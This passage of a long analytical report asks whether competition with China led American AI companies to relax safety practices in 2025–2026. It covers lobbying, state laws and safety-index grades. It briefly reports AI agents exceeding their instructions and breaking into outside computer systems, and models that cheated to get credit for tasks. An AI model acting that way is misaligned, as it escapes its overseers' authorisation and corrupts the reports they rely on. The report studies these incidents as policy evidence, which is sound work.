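Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had endorsed licences for some AI models. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the senators had asked how prior approval would affect America's chances in the global race, so they had already raised the argument against it.

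Altman nevertheless told the committee that he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to help develop AI standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that Altman thought NIST's involvement was unnecessary but could help, while the other three said yes.

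Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, later claimed all four witnesses had agreed that heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* quotes him linking this to beating China. In the remarks quoted there, he does not mention that three of the witnesses wanted federal help with standards.

Smith told the senators that the winner of the race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. If so, the United States and China are competing for customers, and a company that rushes a product to market can describe the decision as either good business or service to the nation.

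China alone does not explain why Altman changed his mind about licences. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official decided it was a sales pitch. Altman had therefore warned about China six years before he endorsed licences and eight years before he rejected government approval.

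Altman might have changed his mind because R1 made the threat seem closer, which would be a respectable reason. But Congress had also changed hands, and OpenAI had much more revenue to protect. thezvi's simpler guess, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, is that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

### Letters to government and launch posts

If companies used China mainly as a lobbying argument, they should mention it when they want something from the government and mention American competitors when they want customers. The launch posts of early 2025 partly fit this pattern. Google's charts for Gemini 2.5 Pro included OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 only with its own earlier models.

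In their posts, OpenAI did compare deep research with the Chinese model R1, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both treated R1 as one competitor among several and gave no special importance to its being Chinese.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company talking about China in two different ways. In January, Altman welcomed DeepSeek as an invigorating competitor. Six weeks later, in a letter to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and compared the risk of relying on it to that of relying on Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The pattern is much weaker for Google, whose letter barely mentioned China.

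The companies also used the letters, which were supposed to be about beating China, to compete with American rivals, though without naming them. Google asked the government to act against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling" and warned that old suppliers were a danger to national security. The obvious target is Microsoft, which competes with Google for government customers. OpenAI wanted agencies to buy directly from frontier laboratories as well as from their usual suppliers. Anthropic told the White House that, on many benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most capable AI system on the market.

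None of this shows what motivated the companies, because executives suit their arguments to their audience. An executive who feared OpenAI and China equally would still talk about China to senators and about benchmarks to customers. OpenAI's "code red" memo about Google is better evidence because Altman wrote it for his own staff.

### Is the race an excuse?

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that technology companies and their allies in national security use the race with China to resist regulation. Its examples predate ChatGPT. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a suggested reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group that represented Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook warned that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former defence officials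 then made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies.

These examples suggest that the China argument was not specific to safety rules. Companies had already used it against antitrust and privacy laws, which raise quite different issues from tests for biological weapons. If a company gives the same reason for opposing every law it dislikes, that reason is probably not the real one. AI Now also notes that China was imposing tougher antitrust and data protection rules on its own companies at the time, so American lobbyists were wrong to imply that Chinese competitors were unregulated.

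Invoking China also seems to work. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* cites Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes most AI regulation. He says that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about the need for American companies to succeed. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is a way to get it done.

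But a belief that serves a company's interests can still be sincere, and it can also be true. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, criticises the companies for presenting AI as a contest between nations, partly because this may provoke China into racing harder. Yet she shares their basic worry that AI is too powerful for a rival to have the advantage, and she finds the same deep conviction in the early writings of Altman and of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Because she is a critic, her view that they are sincere is more believable than the companies' own assurances. Transformer, also critical of the race narrative, accepts that some of its advocates sincerely believe it.

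Whether companies sincerely feared China matters less than both sides seem to think, because a warning affects policy if officials believe it and act on it. Suppose a lobbyist who does not care about China persuades a senator that a safety bill would hand China the lead, and the senator drops the bill. The senator's fear of China has then weakened the rules. Showing that a company was cynical therefore does not rule out China as a cause.

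An executive who sincerely worried about China may still have cut tests for a different reason, such as to launch before Google.

### What the federal government changed

The policy route requires government to have first demanded less of companies. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results. The repeal removed that duty. But the order had not required companies to publish anything or to wait for approval before releasing a model, so even if it had stayed in force, OpenAI could have declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 without violating it.

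DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. R1 could not have prompted the repeal, since Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order on his first day. A more general fear of China may have contributed. Responsible Statecraft reported before the election that Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, had ruled out support for meaningful AI regulation because he wanted to protect America's technological dominance.

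Vance then spoke in Paris on 11 February, warning that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian governments were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. The speech removed no duty, but it may have reassured companies that Washington would not complain if they neglected their promises, including the one they had made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Google's letter in March quoted Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle".

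Vance's speech does not plausibly explain Google's missing report, because Google had already released Gemini 2.0 Pro without a model card six days earlier. OpenAI's deep research also came out before the speech, and the company's even longer delay with GPT-4o's system card dates from 2024, when Biden was president and his order was in force. The companies evidently neglected their promises without encouragement from the Trump administration.

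The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, three months after the last of the four lapses that drew the most complaints. According to Transformer, it opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it recommends removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state regulation. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Companies had never had to follow that guide. The choice of topics suggests that some of the administration's objections to AI policy came from domestic politics and had little to do with China.

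The plan went partly in the other direction on testing, asking CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate Chinese models. Anthropic welcomed what it saw as a stronger commitment to safety testing but complained that the plan still lacked standards for what developers should disclose. The government had kept the institute, as Anthropic wanted, but companies could still choose whether to cooperate with it.

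OpenAI (2025) also praised the plan, in an October letter to the White House, for recognising that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. The company had made much the same points in its March letter.

Of these federal steps, only the repeal of Biden's order removed a duty from the laboratories, which was to report to officials. The promises that the companies broke in 2025 had always been voluntary. The policy route better explains why other duties were never imposed. If Congress had required safety reports in 2023 or 2024, Google's March 2025 launch without one would have broken the law, and its lawyers might well have delayed it.

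It is hard to say how much fear of China contributed to that inaction. Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and the industry invoked China there too, but many other disputes held up the legislation, so the argument may have made no difference. The administration also had financial ties to the industry. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Transformer lists Meta, Amazon and xAI among Sacks's investments. Officials with these ties might have opposed new rules even if China had no AI companies.

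There is even less evidence for the second half of the policy route, in which lenient officials made companies careless. No company said it lapsed in 2025 because the government had stopped asking. The closest case was in February 2026, when Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation as one reason for giving up its promise to pause. But that was a change to a written policy, made a year after the lapses.

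### The states pass their own laws

The next federal effort was meant to prevent new duties. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after the Senate hearing, the House passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the US would lose the AI race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that the China argument persuaded few senators even when it had an excellent opportunity to defeat safety rules.

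Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI had noted in March that preemption would need an act of Congress.

Meanwhile, at the state level, California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, shortly after Anthropic endorsed it, and New York passed its own law in December. Illinois lawmakers then considered a similar bill, SB 315, which would require safety reports from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it in May 2026, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

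OpenAI's support was a major change. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had signed the March 2025 letter that described state laws as a gift to China. He now argued that if enough big states agreed on similar rules, they would create a national standard in practice. He also suggested a worldwide system for governing AI that could include China.

China had not obviously become less of a threat in the meantime, since CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag that month was in line with the gaps of earlier years. Politics explains the change better. Axios reports that the laboratories liked the state rules because they found them acceptable and because a federal standard would be much harder to get. If OpenAI had believed in 2025 that rules like these would make America lose the race, it should have been equally worried in 2026. More likely, it had objected to many conflicting state laws, or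 to stricter ones, and cited China because that was the most persuasive argument.

The China argument may still have influenced what the states demanded. Opponents of SB 1047, including a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. SB 53, which passed a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, focuses on disclosure instead of testing, and companies are easier to win over when a law asks less of them. But Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it applied to large models whether or not anyone used them in risky ways. Responsible Statecraft also notes that the bill's opponents relied on ordinary economic arguments in California, and that appeals to national security were especially effective in Washington.

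That difference would help explain why the states could act when Congress did not. Governors and state legislators don't run foreign policy and wouldn't have to explain to voters if China overtook the United States, but they have to deal with residents who distrust AI. A University of Pennsylvania poll cited by Axios found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.

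The companies continued to spend money to influence the outcome. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen's firm had launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. By May 2026, Axios was describing a fight between funds aligned with OpenAI and others aligned with its American rival Anthropic.

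Google also came to accept more oversight of frontier models. In March 2025 it recommended voluntary tests, industry standards and model cards that developers would not have to publish. Its later paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, suggests a special regulatory organisation for the most advanced models, based on existing bodies, including some that state supreme courts oversee. For less capable models, Google still opposes new federal rules that would duplicate existing law.

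Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. By September the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI. In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had cited the need to stay ahead as a reason to avoid safety rules.

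## Comparing companies: xAI, Anthropic and firms outside the United States

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI face the same Chinese competitors and the same government in Washington, but some of them do far more safety work than others. Pressure from China that affects all five equally cannot explain this difference, though it could still have lowered safety at every one of them.

Chinese competition may not put equal pressure on every company. In early 2025, Meta was more exposed to it than the others because businesses could easily replace its free models with DeepSeek's. If China caused the differences in safety practice between companies, those most exposed to Chinese competition, or most worried about it, should be the least careful.

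The same reasoning applies to domestic rivalry, since all five companies have American rivals. The five differ in how close they are to the lead, how badly they need customers and money, and what kind of product they sell. Foreign companies are a useful comparison because they answer mainly to governments other than the US government.

### xAI's late framework and missing system card

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month, xAI (2025) published only a draft. The company expected the draft to apply to future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. Grok 4 came out less than five months after the draft, so if xAI was already developing the model in February, the draft did not cover it.

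The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, calculated that xAI's update was due on 10 May. xAI missed that date, Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The draft is dated 20 February, which would make the deadline 20 May, but xAI missed that date too. The Midas Project had already found in February that most of the sixteen companies that made promises in Seoul, including Meta and the French developer Mistral, had not fully kept them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

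Musk presented Grok 4 in an hour-long video on the night of 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* quotes him calling the model smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline. Users could try Grok 4 immediately, and a more powerful version cost $300 a month. The day before, Grok had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had already addressed the incident separately, but nobody mentioned it in the video.

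xAI published no system card with the model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that there was still none eight days later, and xAI did not answer her questions about whether one existed. The company had also published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok. The missing card was a lapse under the Seoul commitments, but it was not a decline from the company's earlier practice.

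Safety researchers at two competitors criticised the launch. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's behaviour "completely irresponsible" and wrote that nobody could tell whether Grok had received any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own reports but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented the results. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* also quotes a reply from Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and denied that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

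Barak and Marks had an obvious interest in criticising a competitor, though Barak wrote that "it's not about competition". But anyone could check that xAI had not published a system card, and Hendrycks disputed only the suggestion that the company had not tested the model.

Barak also compared xAI unfavourably with DeepSeek. He listed DeepSeek among the developers that publish system cards and said that users at least sometimes had to trick its R1 model into giving dangerous answers. If he was right, xAI could have done more safety work without doing more than DeepSeek, its best-known Chinese competitor. He may have been too generous to DeepSeek, because independent reviewers were still urging it to publish system cards that December.

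xAI (2025) released a revised framework on 20 August, three months after the later of the two possible deadlines. It describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which leaves xAI free not to use them. At the end of December, xAI (2025) issued another version and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect two days later. A legal deadline seems to have worked better on xAI than its own deadline had, although the pressure from Chinese and American competitors was much the same.

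### Grading the companies

The most thorough comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies after the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects employees who report problems. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey.

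The indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Reviewers give each company one grade in each area they know well, and decide how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each area, then averages the six area scores.

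The table combines these results with those of the two previous editions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Six reviewers graded seven companies in the summer edition, and eight reviewers graded eight companies in the winter edition.

| Company | Country | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
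| OpenAI | US | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | US owner | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | US | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | US | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

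The five American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, so an outsider can infer little about how carefully a company works from its being American. Their average is 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese companies, but Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI in 2026.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions. In 2026 the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, so a model could cross a threshold without any consequence. Part of the drop in rank is less dramatic than it looks, because in winter 2025 only 0.07 points had separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth.

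xAI's score also fell partly because the company skipped the survey for the 2026 edition, after answering it for both 2025 editions. Going by the letter grades, about three quarters of the decline came from governance and information sharing, the two areas that depend most on what a company chooses to disclose. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Meta, which had skipped the survey for both 2025 editions, answered it in 2026 and rose to fourth. But xAI also received an F for current harms in the last two editions, and that area relies on benchmarks and reported incidents. The reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children.

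The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private, and that it has to trust the companies' own reports. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any one model behaves. The scores would underrate a careful company that publishes little and could overrate one that writes well about mediocre work.

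One check that relies less on paperwork supports part of the index's ranking. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behaved when working on their own. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheated to get credit for a task, while xAI's Grok 4.7 often did. But a Google model cheated even more than Grok, although Google DeepMind ranked third in the index and xAI seventh.

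The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. It states in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a two-page summary, that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's fears. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

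If the reviewers are too strict with everyone, they lower every company's grade without changing the order. A bias towards companies that talk about catastrophe the way the Future of Life Institute does would be more serious, because it would help Anthropic most. But that bias should also help xAI, which still received an F even though Musk has warned about AI for over a decade and gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

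### Why xAI does less than its American rivals

Some of the evidence about xAI's motives points to domestic rivalry. Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it. In April 2023, nearly two years before R1, he announced plans for his own AI on Fox News and presented it as a third option beside OpenAI and Google. He was therefore thinking about American competitors when he started the company. When Grok 4 launched, Axios described xAI as racing OpenAI, Anthropic and others to meet investors' expectations, but that was the reporter's description, not Musk's. None of this establishes why xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card.

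xAI was two years old when it released Grok 4, and a young company that is trying to catch up might put off its safety work. But Anthropic published its first safety policy when it was less than three years old, and Meta, which is much older than either of them, scored below xAI in both 2025 editions of the index. xAI did not lack money either, given that it had used far more computing power for Grok 3 than DeepSeek had for R1. A company that can pay for that can pay a few people to write a report.

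Lacking a safety team doesn't fully explain why xAI published so little, because its managers decided whom to hire. If they had wanted to publish system cards, they would have hired people to run the tests and write the cards.

xAI received an F, although Musk's opinions about AI risk should have made it unusually careful. Nolan notes that he has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation. Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, also received an F. A company leader's beliefs about catastrophe, or at least their statements about it, are evidently a poor guide to what the company does.

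Musk's dislike of restrictions on what a chatbot may say could matter more. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch article by Kyle Wiggers that described Grok as cruder than Gemini and ChatGPT and reported that it would undress photos of women on request. A company with few ways to stand out from ChatGPT might offer fewer restrictions as a selling point. That would still be domestic rivalry, but it would influence the kind of product a company sells, even without a hurried launch. It would also explain why the problem lasted, since a company that skips its report because it is in a hurry can publish one a few weeks later, as Google did.

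In the race model, a company just behind the leader takes the biggest risks, and one too far behind to win gains nothing by being careless. xAI fit the first description in July 2025, when it claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In June 2026 it was about 12 points behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, a gap of more than ten months of progress, but its safety grade had fallen, contrary to the model. If competition was still the reason, xAI was competing for something other than first place, such as investment or users who want fewer restrictions.

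### Anthropic's hawkishness and its grades

Anthropic voices concern about China at least as publicly as any of its American competitors. It asked for tighter limits on chip exports than they did, and in September 2025 it stopped selling its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which cost it revenue. Yet it had the highest overall safety grade in all three editions, and it led in five of the six areas in 2026. Someone who blames fear of China for relaxed safety practice would have expected a low grade.

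Anthropic's record shows that a company can fear China without being careless, though Anthropic might be even more careful without that fear. Several of its founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, so the company may have started with much stricter safety practices than the others and then relaxed them. It gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, but the reasons it published concern competitors in general and would apply equally to careless competitors in San Francisco.

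The index is a poor tool for detecting that kind of decline. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, although it dropped its pause promise during that time. The reviewers credited it for detailed risk definitions and outside reviews, but one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Four companies with very different grades all moved in the same direction, as would be expected if they shared a pressure. China is one such pressure, but so are competition with each other, rapid technical progress and a government that opposes regulation. Comparing the four companies cannot separate these causes, because each cause affected all four.

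### Mistral

Mistral, the only company in the index that is neither American nor Chinese, came last. The reviewers criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and lack of a published safety framework. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and Tegmark told AFP he was very disappointed to see a European company at the bottom, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

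Fear of China in Washington cannot explain much of the poor safety practice at Mistral, a French company. American officials do not decide what Mistral has to test, and its obligations would not change if they stopped asking American companies for safety reports. If looser American policy were the main reason for poor safety practice, Mistral should have done better than similar American companies.

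Competition from Chinese products is harder to rule out. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, so it competes with DeepSeek and Alibaba much as Meta did in 2025. It also competes with OpenAI and Google for European businesses. Mistral is therefore free of only one of the pressures on American companies, and commercial competition from China or the United States could explain its last place.

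The index does not show whether Mistral had become less careful, because the institute had never graded the company before. The Midas Project had already found in February 2025 that Mistral was not keeping its Seoul promises in full. Mistral's case is evidence about why a company might have poor safety practice, and those reasons may differ from the reasons another company's practice gets worse.

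Mistral also objected to the method. It told Axios that because its models are open, its business customers decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. It argued that it would also be risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force, because a hospital that runs a Mistral model on its own computers may well want different safeguards from a bank, and outside researchers can examine an open model more closely than a closed one.

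A company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework and test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Such tests matter more for open models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Meta released its Llama models openly and still published a framework. Companies outside the United States have published frameworks too. METR's list of companies with one includes Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

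### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

The three Chinese companies could be under pressure from the same international race as the American ones. A manager at DeepSeek might cut safety tests because of competition from OpenAI or Alibaba, just as a manager at OpenAI might because of competition from DeepSeek or Google. The Chinese companies' low grades therefore fit the theory that the race between the countries weakens safety in both, but they fit ordinary commercial rivalry equally well.

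The Chinese companies' scores may also be low because of how the index works. In the summer 2025 edition, the institute admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower these scores. Companies score higher if they write and publish their own rules. China already had regulations for generative AI, so companies there had less reason to write their own. The staff who collected the evidence may also have missed documents in Chinese.

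The institute tried to correct for this in the two later editions. In winter 2025 the reviewers praised the Chinese companies for practices that the law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The institute judged that these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. For the 2026 edition, the reviewers received a summary of Chinese regulation for each area. They still gave low grades, and described leaving control of highly advanced AI entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

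The objection is fair when it concerns paperwork. If the law requires a company to report serious incidents, it hardly matters whether the company has also published a policy on them. But the objection does not excuse Z.ai, which by June 2026 had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, more than a year after the deadline.

Chinese companies did relatively better where the reviewers looked more at models and less at documents. For current harms in 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, which was higher than the grades of two of the five American companies, Meta (D-) and xAI (F). DeepSeek received a D-. These grades make it hard to argue that the American companies had to neglect safety to keep up with China.

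DeepSeek's overall score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47 within a year, though it had no published safety framework at any point. Its practices may have changed, but the panel, the indicators and the information about Chinese law also changed. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting xAI's fall, which was almost exactly as large as DeepSeek's.

### Do the companies that talk most about China do worst?

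The five American companies can be ranked by how strongly they invoke China and by their safety scores. If the companies that invoke China most had the lowest scores, that would suggest that fear of China was one cause of the differences in scores.

In their March 2025 letters to the White House, OpenAI stressed competition with China most, followed by Anthropic and then Google. The letters can't be used to rank Meta and xAI, so their places are based on scattered remarks by Mark Zuckerberg and Musk and are little better than guesses.

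| Company | Rank for invoking China | Main reason for that rank | Safety rank among the five, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its letter | 2 |
| Anthropic | 2 | Cited China and R1 when it asked for chip limits and more testing | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that the world's open-source standard should be American | 4 |
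| Google | 4 | Named China only in a passage about patents | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | Musk said in 2023 that China was interested in cooperating on AI rules | 5 |

The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies, and *d* as the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is

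*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The ranking of companies by how much they invoke China closely matches their ranking by safety grade. xAI holds the same place in both and the other four companies each move by one place, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The companies that invoke China most therefore tend to have the best safety grades, the opposite of what a simple version of the China explanation predicts.

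The correlation falls to 0.6 when xAI is excluded. It is also 0.6, with or without xAI, when calculated from the summer 2025 grades, which are closer in time to the letters.

None of these results is strong. If five companies were ranked at random, the correlation with the safety ranking would be 0.8 or more about 7% of the time (8 of the 120 possible orders). With four companies, it would be 0.6 or more about 21% of the time.

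The guesses about Meta and xAI are an even bigger problem. If the order of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stays fixed and the other two companies can go anywhere in the ranking, the correlation with the 2026 grades ranges from −0.7 to 0.9. Finding a few speeches in which Musk and Zuckerberg warned about China could reverse the result.

The safety grades also depend partly on lobbying, because one indicator covers a company's attitude to AI safety laws. A company that cites China to oppose such laws loses marks, whatever it does in its laboratories. This scoring should lower the grades of companies that often talk about China, so it cannot explain the positive correlation.

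A company's fear of China and its safety work could both come from a belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful, without either causing the other. A company that believes this has reason to test its models carefully and to worry about what China would do with the same technology. Anthropic fits that description well.

Two rankings of four companies would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24. All of these correlations would also be the same if China had lowered every American company's score by half a point.

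## When companies slowed down or tightened safeguards

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some training or a release on safety grounds while their rivals carried on. Google was launching Gemini Flash models at a record pace that summer, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. If the three companies had to cut precautions to keep up, they should not have been able to pause like this. Either the pressure to keep up was weaker than they had implied, or the delays were too short to do them much harm.

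OpenAI and Anthropic acted after incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions during tests or training and got into outside computer systems.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI first paused training after an incident in July. By the end of that month, Altman had said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) noted.

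The post's second reason for slowing down was that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it would delay the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

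After another incident, OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September. It again stopped reinforcement learning and also stopped running its most advanced models internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

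In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, attributed the decision to security. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Customers would dislike both faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back.

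By December 2026 OpenAI had resumed frontier training and replaced the model it had shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and OpenAI advertised it as better than Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work. The timing may have been deliberate, but the two companies launch so often that it could easily be a coincidence.

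### How much ground the delays could have cost

The table compares OpenAI's delays with two measures of its lead. A model at the top of Epoch AI's index typically stayed there for about seven weeks, and Chinese developers were about seven months behind.

| OpenAI's delay | Length | Share of seven weeks at the top | Share of a seven-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training pause | 14 days | 29% | 7% |
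| September pause | 11 days | 22% | 5% |
| From shelving GPT-6.1 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | About 49 days | 100% | 23% |

These percentages are upper limits. Much of OpenAI's other work continued during the first pause, and GPT-6.1 was not yet due for release when the company shelved it.

A manager who worried only about China could have approved both training pauses without much anxiety, so the pauses are poor evidence about whether worry about China would stop an American company from pausing for six months.

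The two pauses are better evidence about domestic rivalry. In June OpenAI was only about a week ahead of Anthropic, and both pauses lasted longer than that. This rules out the most extreme version of the domestic explanation, in which a lab cannot stop for even a few days. A milder version is still possible, because both pauses were shorter than the roughly three weeks of precautions that a one-week lead over an American rival allows in the worked example, which uses invented numbers.

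The new safeguards may be more telling than the pauses, because OpenAI has to keep devoting resources to them. It now monitors its advanced models during training and evaluations that use tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for something else. OpenAI evidently accepted this substantial burden without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

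The investigation itself was cheap. Experts told Fortune it had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, and by November OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

By 2026, developers themselves had more to lose from carelessness than in 2025. A developer bears only part of the harm when a stranger misuses its model, but when OpenAI's own agents break into another company's computers, OpenAI has to apologise, repair its systems and explain itself to the government. Competition could therefore have led companies to neglect misuse by strangers while leaving them with good reasons to prevent break-ins by their own agents. The companies' restraint in 2026 is consistent with that, and it does not rule out that rivalry contributed to the missing reports of 2025.

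### Anthropic and Meta

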